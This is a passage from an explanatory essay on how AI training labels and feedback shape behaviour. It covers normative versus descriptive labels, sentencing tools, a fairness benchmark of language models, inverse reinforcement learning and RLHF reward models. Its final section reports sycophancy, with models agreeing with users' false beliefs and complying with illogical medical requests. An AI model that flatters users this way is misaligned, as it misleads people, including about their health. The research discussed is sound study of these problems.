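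None of these checks rules out a simpler explanation, that mistakes accumulate under the if-then rule. Under that rule, a yes to any one feature question counts as a violation. If people carelessly answer yes to 5 per cent of questions, asking about three features produces about 14 per cent false violations, compared with 5 per cent from a single question about the violation itself. Accumulated mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference between the conditions, because people in the normative condition were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present for 11 of the 12 features.

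The researchers conjecture that people think a wrongful accusation is worse than a missed violation. Someone who wrongly calls a dog aggressive in a survey only makes a mistake about a photograph, but someone who wrongly says that it breaks the rule may harm its owner. As with the cut-offs for acting on a risk score, the worse a wrongful accusation seems, the surer a person should be before making one. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent, and if a wrongful accusation is twice as bad, it is 67 per cent. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that a dog is aggressive will then answer yes to the factual question and no to the question about the rule, without being inconsistent. *Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration* (2023) similarly suggests that the two groups imagined different consequences and adjusted their labels.

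Balagopalan told Zewe that the team did not explicitly test why the difference arises. An experiment could test this by varying the penalty. If the conjecture is right, people should find fewer violations when the owner faces eviction than when the penalty is only a letter.

### From dogs to bail

Zewe suggests that a model trained on descriptive labels may be stricter than a person when deciding whether someone is likely to reoffend, which could lead to higher bail or longer sentences. Balagopalan and colleagues also mention risk scores as a case in which courts use factual predictions to make normative judgments.

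The experiment is weak evidence that recidivism scores have the same problem. Its participants gave their opinion of a photograph, and they were more generous when that opinion amounted to an accusation. Recidivism scores are trained on records of later events, usually arrests, not on opinions about whether defendants look dangerous. These records are a flawed proxy for offending, but their flaws don't come from labellers withholding the benefit of the doubt.

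A forecast also differs from a finding that somebody broke a rule. A judge at a bail hearing has to consider what the defendant will do if released, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measures judges' decisions on that basis. The judge is therefore predicting the same thing as the score, whereas the two groups of labellers were answering different questions.

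The participants were also crowd workers applying codes with three features, not judges applying criminal law. The researchers hope to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. Survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that people would be as lenient when judging crimes as they were when judging lunches. *Error Aversions and Due Process* describes national surveys of more than 12,000 people in the United States, most of whom considered convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. A sizeable minority thought the wrongful acquittal was worse. If the researchers' conjecture is correct, people with these views should show little leniency, or even severity, when the accusation is a crime. However, the respondents were answering a general question, and people may be more cautious when judging a particular defendant.

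Evidence from real bail hearings seems at first to support Zewe. In the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges did not see the tool's recommendation in 943 cases. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant without a deposit. In 89, the judge required cash bail but the tool recommended release without it. The tool was therefore harsher in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

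But the cause probably lies in the county's own formula for turning scores into recommendations, which partly reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, concluded that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a jurisdiction gives enough weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. A county that wants milder recommendations can change its formula without relabelling the training data.

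The experiment is more relevant to software that actually looks for violations. Balagopalan and colleagues cite systems that check clothing on construction sites, watch students during online exams and help police identify illegal videos. They strongly suspect that developers routinely train such systems on factual labels, but say they can't prove it because too few developers disclose their methods.

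### Written guidelines and personal opinions

The word "descriptive" has a different meaning in earlier research on labelling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling descriptive when it invites people to give their own opinions, and prescriptive when it asks everyone to apply one view set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its own hate speech policy needs prescriptive ones.

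In one study, 60 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They worked in three groups of 20, each with different instructions. Kappa measures how much labelers agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
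| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who were given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions. A brief rule evidently leaves people to fill in the details themselves.

Balagopalan and colleagues class both of these methods as descriptive in their own sense, because people say whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a policy. That label seems to fit the prescriptive method a little less well, since checking a post against detailed criteria is close to applying a rule. Detailed guidelines might also shrink the gap between facts and judgments. The pet code, for example, left people to decide what "large" meant, and a weight limit would leave them less room to give the benefit of the doubt. Neither team tested this. High agreement would not show that the gap had shrunk, because 20 people could agree that a post meets the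 criteria for hate speech and then decline to say that the company should punish its author.

Guidelines also have gaps, where labellers fall back on their own views, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. They cite research in which special instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they used for each label, since this information is usually lost. A developer could then see which guidelines people interpret differently. Balagopalan's experiment collected similar information by asking people in the normative condition which features justified their judgment.

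### Whether normative labels bring in prejudice

One objection to normative labels is that human judgments are often prejudiced. If managers enforce a dress code more strictly against Black employees, a model trained on their decisions will do the same. A developer might reasonably prefer to ask labelers only how long a skirt is and have the software apply the dress code equally to everyone.

Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice does not seem to explain their results, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where labellers had little opportunity to discriminate against a protected group. They also point out that facts can carry bias, as arrest records do. Both replies are sound, but the objection remains, since people who judge meals without prejudice may still be prejudiced when they judge other people.

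The researchers' main proposal is that developers collect new judgments in a setting designed to limit bias, instead of copying past decisions. For a dress code, this might mean blurring faces, as the researchers did with their own photographs, and asking several people from different backgrounds about each outfit. They did not test whether models trained on such judgments are less biased.

The proposal would also be expensive. The researchers paid about $23,800 to have 20 people label each of 8,000 items in each of three conditions, or roughly 5 cents per person for each item. Judges and doctors charge far more and need longer to read a case. Collecting normative labels only for a test set would be cheaper and would at least reveal the problem. Another cheaper option, which the researchers plan to try, is to train a model on descriptive labels and then fine-tune it on a small number of normative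 ones.

It is also debatable whether the lenient judgments are right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or judge first and then give reasons. They note that juries do not usually report findings of fact before their verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes the reasons. But a landlord may want a strict ban on large dogs because neighbours are too forgiving. Software trained on descriptive labels might then match the landlord's intention better than software trained on normative ones, so whether it is misaligned depends on which kind of label the landlord asked for.

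### Asking language models what is likely and what is right

A language model can be asked either kind of question without new labels, but it may not treat them differently. In Hofmann's mock trials, for example, it was unclear whether the models were recommending a verdict or predicting what a court would do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes both kinds of question. Its descriptive questions call for a forecast of what will happen to people, rather than a judgment about the features of an item.

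The benchmark contains 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. In one scenario, a judge in Portland, Oregon, is sentencing two men for loitering. Both have full-time jobs and no criminal record, and the probation department recommends the same fine and community service for each. One is White and aged 18 to 30, and the other is Black and aged 30 to 60. One prompt asks what sentence each man is most likely to receive, and another tells the model that it is the decision-maker and asks what each sentence should be.

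The team measures

separation = share of scenarios with equal outcomes when deciding − share with equal outcomes when predicting

A model can score close to 1 if it predicts unequal treatment where it is common but always treats the two people alike in its own decisions. The table shows results for the 100 criminal justice scenarios and the average over all six fields, which also include hiring, housing, education, customer service and content moderation.

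| Model | Equal sentences when deciding | Equal sentences when predicting | Separation in criminal justice | Average separation in six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 24% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98% | 38% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | −0.14 |

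When they had to choose a sentence, all six models treated the two defendants alike almost every time, so the differences in separation come from their predictions. GPT-5.5 always predicted equal sentences, which may be a failure to describe real courts or reasonable caution about guessing. The score does not distinguish these because it does not measure whether predictions are correct.

The equal sentences are encouraging, but they don't contradict Hofmann's results. This benchmark states each person's race explicitly, while Hofmann found the worst prejudice when dialect was a model's only clue to race. The scenarios also came from a language model, and real defendants never differ only in race.

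The averages are lower than the criminal justice scores partly because of how the researchers worded some prompts. In 255 scenarios, including all those on hiring and housing, the prompt told the model to select one candidate, so it could treat both alike only by refusing. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose from −0.14 to 0.02 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.52 to 0.76. In a simplified prompt, deleting "likely" from the descriptive question reduced GPT-OSS 120B's average from 0.51 to 0.06.

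Forced choices also depended on the order of the candidates. The main test always listed the person from the historically favoured group first. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the other person) to 1 (always choosing the favoured one), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68 in hiring, counting only the cases where it made a choice. This looks like strong discrimination. But when the researchers reversed the order, the score became −0.91. The two effects can be separated:

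preference for the favoured group = (0.68 + (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ −0.11

preference for whoever comes first = (0.68 − (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ 0.80

The model was mostly choosing the first name on the list. All six models did this, and once the researchers averaged over both orders, all six slightly or moderately favored the disadvantaged candidate in hiring. An employer using a model to compare applicants in pairs would need to run every comparison in both orders. The separation scores were more stable. Reversing the order changed no model's average by more than 0.15, and the ranking stayed the same.

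The benchmark's standard of equal treatment is open to dispute. Supporters of affirmative action would say that an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates should sometimes prefer the one from the disadvantaged group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness can require treating groups differently, and finds that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks assumed otherwise. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the 2025 paper's questions, on subjects such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation, to test whether ten models recognise when different treatment is justified.

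Bhargava and colleagues accept that their standard is contested, but say that the separation score is meaningful under either view because it ignores which candidate the model prefers. This is not quite right. Suppose a model always predicts that an employer will pick the White candidate, but always picks the equally qualified Black candidate when it has to decide. A supporter of affirmative action might want this difference, but the model's separation score would be zero because it never answers "equal" to either question. A model that picked the White candidate both times would get the same score.

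## Inferring norms from what people do

Many developers have only a record of past decisions, such as ten years of criminal sentences, without factual labels or fresh judgments about a rule. They hope to recover the standards behind those decisions, but the same decisions can come from a rule, a wish or a habit.

### Rules, wishes and habits

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and will enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, norms usually show up as regular behaviour that social pressure keeps in place. A preference is one person's ranking of options, which nobody else has to share. A statistical regularity is only a pattern in what people do.

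In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) point out that cheating is common but few people consider it permissible. Their program learns norms from plain English and stores how common a behavior is separately from whether it is permitted. It treats "People never eat on the bus" as a statement about frequency and "You should not eat on the bus" as one about permission. They also describe a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells is evidently allowed, but the child watching can't tell whether it is required.

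Suppose a court's records show that judges jailed 60 per cent of defendants from other states and 30 per cent of similar local defendants. The court's guidelines may call for this difference, the judges may personally dislike the risk of releasing people from other states, or they may be repeating a habit that nobody has examined. A program that imitates the records will reproduce the gap in all three cases, but a court that wants its norms followed would want that only in the first case.

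### Should a system aim at norms or preferences?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They object to using preferences as the target for several reasons. Knowing that someone prefers one option to another doesn't reveal why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in a new situation. Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Some options have no clear ranking, such as staying poor in a democracy and moving to a richer country without political freedom. People may also want things that no decent assistant should help with.

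They accept that learning preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Sentencing is different because it involves moral dilemmas and the judge acts on behalf of others. A sentencing program that satisfied the judge's preferences perfectly could still break the rules of the judge's office.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the use of preferences. In Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that trying to put values into machines is a mistake, because getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while remaining uncertain about the answer. He adds that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's satisfaction would automatically respect cultural differences, because its choices would reflect the wishes of the people they affected.

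A preference-based system can also represent norms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow depending on what they expect others to do and what they think others expect of them. For example, a judge might follow a sentencing guideline only if other judges do. A developer could add a term for this condition to a model of the judge's preferences.

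Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such models a partial solution because they cannot show whether a norm's influence on a person is good. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own proposal. A developer who infers norms from a court's behaviour may learn an unjust norm, and negotiation among the people affected helps only if they reject it. The stronger argument for norms is the practical one that courts and hospitals have already written down many of the standards for their roles, so a developer can check a system against them without knowing what any judge or doctor privately wanted.

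Much alignment research uses preferences as a stand-in for values without examining that choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward, a number measuring how good each outcome is, and the program searches for actions that lead to a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed actions.

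It needs observed choices and an assumption about how the chooser turns rewards into choices. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip:

P(choice) is proportional to exp(*β* × expected reward of that choice)

If *β* is 0, the person chooses at random. As *β* grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. The program then looks for rewards that make the observed choices likely.

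Consider an invented judge who has to jail or release each defendant before trial. Let jailing someone cost 1 unit, and let a missed hearing cost *w* units. Releasing a defendant with a risk *p* of missing court then has an expected cost of *wp*. Under the formula above,

log(chance of jail / chance of release) = *β*(*wp* − 1)

The judge jails 73 per cent of defendants whose risk is 40 per cent. The left-hand side is then about 1, and several combinations of *β* and *w* fit:

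| Assumed *β* | Inferred cost of a missed hearing, *w* | Predicted share jailed at 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 38% |
| 5 | 3 | 12% |

A developer who assumes that the judge is erratic concludes that she cares more about missed hearings. The developer can find out which of the three combinations of *β* and *w* is right by looking at defendants with a 20 per cent risk, because each combination predicts a different share in jail. If the judge jails 38 per cent of them, *β* is 2 and *w* is 3.75. But this works only if her mistakes are random slips of the assumed kind.

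### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that different rewards can explain the same choices, even if the chooser never makes a mistake. If the invented judge always releases defendants with a 20 per cent risk and always jails those with a 40 per cent risk, then *w* could be anything from 2.5 to 5. A reward of zero for every outcome also fits, because every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

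Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best choice unchanged. More varied observations can reduce the rest. For example, watching the judge decide cases with a 30 per cent risk would narrow the range for *w*. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that more observations cannot solve.

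### Values or errors

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes). An observer sees only the actions. The researchers assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer would reveal nothing new.

Even then, any reward is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person may want what they seem to want and pursue it fairly well, want the exact opposite and always work against it, or want nothing and act from reflex. All three combinations of reward and planner produce identical behaviour, and a machine that serves the wrong reward could do great harm.

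Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and finds that it doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a pair can compute the behaviour from it with a short extra program, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The reflex pair needs only the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
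3. The perverse pair needs only two minus signs more than the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple.
4. The sensible pair probably contains much more information than the behaviour alone, because it has to specify exactly how large each human bias is.

Preferring simpler explanations therefore favours the reflex explanation and can't distinguish the sensible one from its opposite. The last step is a plausible conjecture. The researchers support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, more so for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair was very short, though that would build the answer into the language.

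### A racial gap in sentencing records

Suppose that, for the same offence and criminal record, a court's judges give White defendants 12 months on average and Black defendants 15, and that the records omit nothing relevant. A developer who wants to know what the judges were trying to do can write

sentence = intended sentence + mistake

and find several explanations that fit:

| Explanation | Intended for White defendants | Intended for Black defendants | Mistake |
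|---|---|---|---|
| Judges misjudge Black defendants | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months too many for Black defendants |
| Judges want the gap | 12 months | 15 months | None |
| Judges are too soft on White defendants | 15 months | 15 months | 3 months too few for White defendants |

A program that learned the judges' aims would recommend 12 months for everyone if the first explanation is right, keep the existing gap if the second is, and recommend 15 months for everyone if the third is. Another million cases from the same court would not help determine which is right, because each case records the sentence but not how much of it was a mistake.

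The problem arises in real data too, as in Stevenson and Doleac's doubts about whether judges' leniency towards young defendants was really bad prediction.

### What can separate the two

People distinguish each other's aims from their mistakes every day, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving the machine a small set of them.

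Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. On this view, many biases come from thinking quickly to save time and attention, so a machine should give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. The assumption rules out the perverse judge, because she would have to spend effort working against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had already discussed related ideas and thought them extremely hard to put into practice.

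Suppose the racial gap in the invented court were 4 months when judges decided a case in five minutes and 1 month when they spent an hour on a similar case. This would favour the first or third explanation, since a deliberate gap should remain after an hour's thought. Interviews would also help, as would hiding the defendant's race from some judges and seeing whether they later stood by their sentences. But all of this evidence needs interpretation, because a judge who wants to treat Black defendants more harshly might use the extra hour to produce a more defensible sentence, and might lie in an interview.

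The theorem rules out learning aims from behaviour only when developers make no assumptions, and nobody has to work that way. Developers should state their assumptions, because the sentences that the program recommends depend on them.

The developer of a sentencing program may not need to know whether judges intended the gap or produced it by mistake. If the law requires judges to ignore race, the gap breaks the norms of their role either way, so a developer who aims at those norms can reject the second row of the table. But the law does not specify whether the right sentence is 12 months or 15.

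### Letting the person teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore benefit when the person shows the robot what they want and the robot learns it.

People should behave differently when they know a program is learning from them. A triage nurse who simply does her job may never have to choose between a child with a high fever and an old man with chest pain, so a program that watches her may not learn how she would rank them. If she knows it is learning, she can make up such a case and decide it.

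It also gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose that a program is 70 per cent sure that a doctor wants a patient sent home. Sending the patient home is worth 10 if the program is right and −20 if it is wrong, and asking the doctor costs 1. Then

value of acting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

value of asking = 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

so the program should ask. In Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, this kind of uncertainty about the true objective is the basis of a new model for AI, which he expects to make machines easier to control and more deferential.

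The program defers only while it is uncertain. At 99 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 8.9, so the program acts. If misleading records caused that confidence, it will act wrongly without asking.

Old records are also a poor substitute for deliberate teaching. Judges who sentenced defendants in 2010 were not trying to show a program what they valued, and they can't answer questions about their decisions. A court could instead ask its current judges to decide a set of test cases chosen to reveal their reasons. The program would still need a model of the judges' mistakes, because current judges can be biased too.

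### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Developers who write down an objective usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat the stated objective as evidence about the true one, and only for those situations:

P(true objective given stated objective) is proportional to P(stated objective given true objective) × P(true objective)

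The last factor is how likely each true objective seemed beforehand. The one before it comes from assuming that designers usually choose objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(stated objective given true objective) is proportional to exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how well the resulting behaviour would satisfy the true objective in the design setting. For each true objective, the probabilities of everything the designer might have stated add up to 1.

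Take an invented program that chooses between two drugs. Its designer, who was thinking only of adults, scored drug A at 10 and drug B at 6. There are three candidates for what the designer really wants:

| True objective | A for adults | B for adults | A for children | B for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better for everyone | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| A is better for adults but harms children | 10 | 6 | −100 | 6 |
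| B is better for everyone | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Let *β* be 1, and suppose that the designer could have stated only this objective or one that favours B. Under either of the first two candidates, the chance of stating the objective that favours A is

exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(6)) ≈ 0.98

Under the third it is about 0.02. If all three candidates seemed equally likely beforehand, the first two are now about 49.5 per cent likely each and the third about 1 per cent. The program should confidently give adults A. For a child, A has an expected value of about −45 and B about 6, so the program chooses B. A program that took the stated scores literally would give the child A.

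The caution comes from the prior probabilities, because the designer's scores contain no information about children. If the program had assigned harm to children only a hundredth of the probability of safety, A's expected value for a child would be about 8.9, and the program would give A. The 2017 paper's robots planned for bad possibilities instead of relying on the average. In its simulated test, the designer gave a robot rewards for crossing grass and dirt but had not thought of lava. The robot using inverse reward design largely avoided the lava when it appeared.

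This idea would help with some of the earlier cases of misapplied data. COMPAS's makers designed it mainly for treatment and supervision, so a system built on this principle would treat the label "high risk" as weak evidence about how long a sentence should be. But such a system needs information about the setting the designer intended, which the Kaggle stroke and diabetes files lacked. It also has to detect when the setting has changed, and a program that never receives a patient's age can't detect a move from adults to children.

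Inverse reward design offers little protection when the objective was wrong from the start. It assumes that designers choose well in the setting they know. The health-cost algorithm went wrong in the hospitals it was designed for, yet inverse reward design would treat predicted cost as good evidence of what its designers wanted there. Caution can also cause problems, as the Thai clinics found with the eye-screening system.

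### Learning a group's norms by watching it

The methods discussed so far try to recover one person's objective. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents simulated agents that try to learn the rules of a whole group. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own desires but mostly comply with a shared set of norms, and infers which obligations and prohibitions best explain their behaviour.

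For example, a newcomer to a park might think there is a 10 per cent chance of a rule against crossing the lawn. Without a rule, half of the people in a hurry would cross. With one, 5 per cent would. The newcomer then sees five people in a hurry walk round:

odds of a rule = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 2.75

which is a probability of about 73 per cent. If the lawn were muddy and hardly anyone wanted to cross it, the same five walkers would be almost no evidence, because they would have walked round anyway. The newcomer needs some idea of what people want in order to see what a norm is stopping them from doing.

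In the simulations, newcomers learned an existing group's norms from cases where members followed or broke them. Groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms could also converge on a shared set, which made the norms stable and easier for later arrivals to learn. But convergence doesn't make a norm fair, or even show that it existed beforehand. An agent that expects to find shared norms might mistake a widespread prejudice for one.

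*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a similar task. It places a model as a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden rule about, for example, which door to use. There are 50 such rules, all deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by remembering ordinary manners. The model has 200 steps to learn the rule, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. It passes the test that follows only if it completes its task without breaking the rule.

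| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 rules) | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly follow known rules, so its main difficulty was working out what the rules were. The human figure exaggerates people's advantage because it counts only the best performance on each rule.

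The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after it was penalised itself. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both others' behaviour and their own experience. Training a small model on some of the rules raised its success on new ones from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but the model still learned little from other agents' behaviour.

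A program that reads old court records has only evidence of what people did, so it would have to infer norms from that. Hospitals and courts also would not want a system that has to break each rule to learn it.

### Beyond simulations

Inverse reinforcement learning works outside the laboratory when people's aims are fairly simple. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used it to learn from drivers' journeys and suggest routes closer to those that drivers choose. Most drivers want a quick and easy trip, and a slightly wrong guess delays them by a few minutes. A related method, training chatbots on people's ratings and comparisons, is also in everyday use.

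The evidence that machines can learn a community's norms is much weaker. NormGym is a grid world in which the other agents follow scripts, the rule never changes, and every agent sees each violation immediately. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer models of value, partly because ordinary preference models cannot represent shared norms, but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

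Court records contain something like NormGym's red crosses, because appeal courts overturn some sentences. A program could learn from these reversals which sentences the legal system considers unacceptable. But they would be selective labels, because an appeal court reviews only the cases that reach it.

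## Learning norms from human feedback

If old records don't show what judges or doctors were aiming at, a developer can ask people directly which of two outputs is better. Chatbot makers do this on a large scale, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But these people's judgements are also training data, and can go wrong in the same ways as diagnoses and arrest records.

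### From comparisons to a reward

Training starts with a language model that has already learned from general text. The developer gives it a prompt and samples two or more answers, and a person called a rater picks the better one. After many thousands of these comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* meant to reflect how much people would approve of it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

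P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

A rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. The scores fit best when the formula gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning, so

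*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, a system that simply maximises reward will give A every time, because A's reward only has to be slightly higher than the alternative's. The other 40 per cent never get the answer they prefer.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result:

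new chance of an answer is proportional to original chance × exp(*k* × *r*)

Here *k* sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often and *k* is 1, the new model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. If *k* is 10, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the original model. If that model gave B nine times out of ten and *k* is 1, the new model gives A only 14 per cent of the time, although most raters prefer A.

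The scores also don't show what kind of disagreement there was. The reward model learns the same difference in score whether 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, or all 100 choose A 60 per cent of the time.

### Raters who leave people out

Suppose a chatbot advises people with stomach pain. Answer A suggests waiting until morning and answer B suggests going to hospital tonight. Raters in cities prefer A 60 per cent of the time. Raters in remote areas, who couldn't get help quickly if the pain grew worse, prefer it 20 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the raters live in cities, A wins 52 per cent of the comparisons, and a system that maximises reward always gives A. If half the raters lived in remote areas, A would win 40 per cent and the system would always give B.

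Outsiders can seldom check for this because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out, most reward datasets come with little information about who rated the answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that researchers often screen raters and typically prefer a minimum level of education. The pool can also be small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 raters for the 169,352 comparisons in HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each.

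The choice of raters can change how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. The team then fine-tuned seven models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings for each group. Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White people's instead of Black people's, raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points.

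This is close to a counterfactual test, though each person rated only five answers, so the groups did not all judge the same ones. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but if its toxicity scores match women's judgments more closely than men's, some of the difference comes from its scoring.

Other researchers have compared finished models with different groups of people. Elle compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Ranking 60 demographic groups by how closely their views matched each model's gave a fairly similar order across the models, which came closest to people from the South with less formal education. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 language models with 100 American annotators and found a different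 pattern. All 11 came closest to people under 40, and eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000.

The two studies may have reached different results because they asked different questions. Elle compared opinions, while Galarnyk and colleagues asked how many people would agree with a rule of thumb, which requires a prediction about a norm. Neither study varied the raters, so neither shows that feedback caused the pattern it found.

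### Values that feedback does not replace

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it inherits associations from general text. To measure these, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama words about individual achievement and freedom.

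The team then trained its own reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the starting model. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during training, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. A gap with a third family, Qwen, remained even then. In reward models that another team had trained by a different method, a large gap between Gemma and Llama remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

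One-word answers are a crude measure of values, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. Still, the experiment shows that two developers can use the same feedback and get different values. A hospital that collected a few thousand comparisons from its own doctors might still get a reward model that largely reflects web text. This may also partly explain why covert prejudice against a dialect can persist after feedback training.

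### Approval as a proxy

Raters record what they approve of, which is a proxy for what is right. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and 55 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that politely corrects the mistake. A system that maximises reward will always agree. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter or agree with users.

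*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed HH and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

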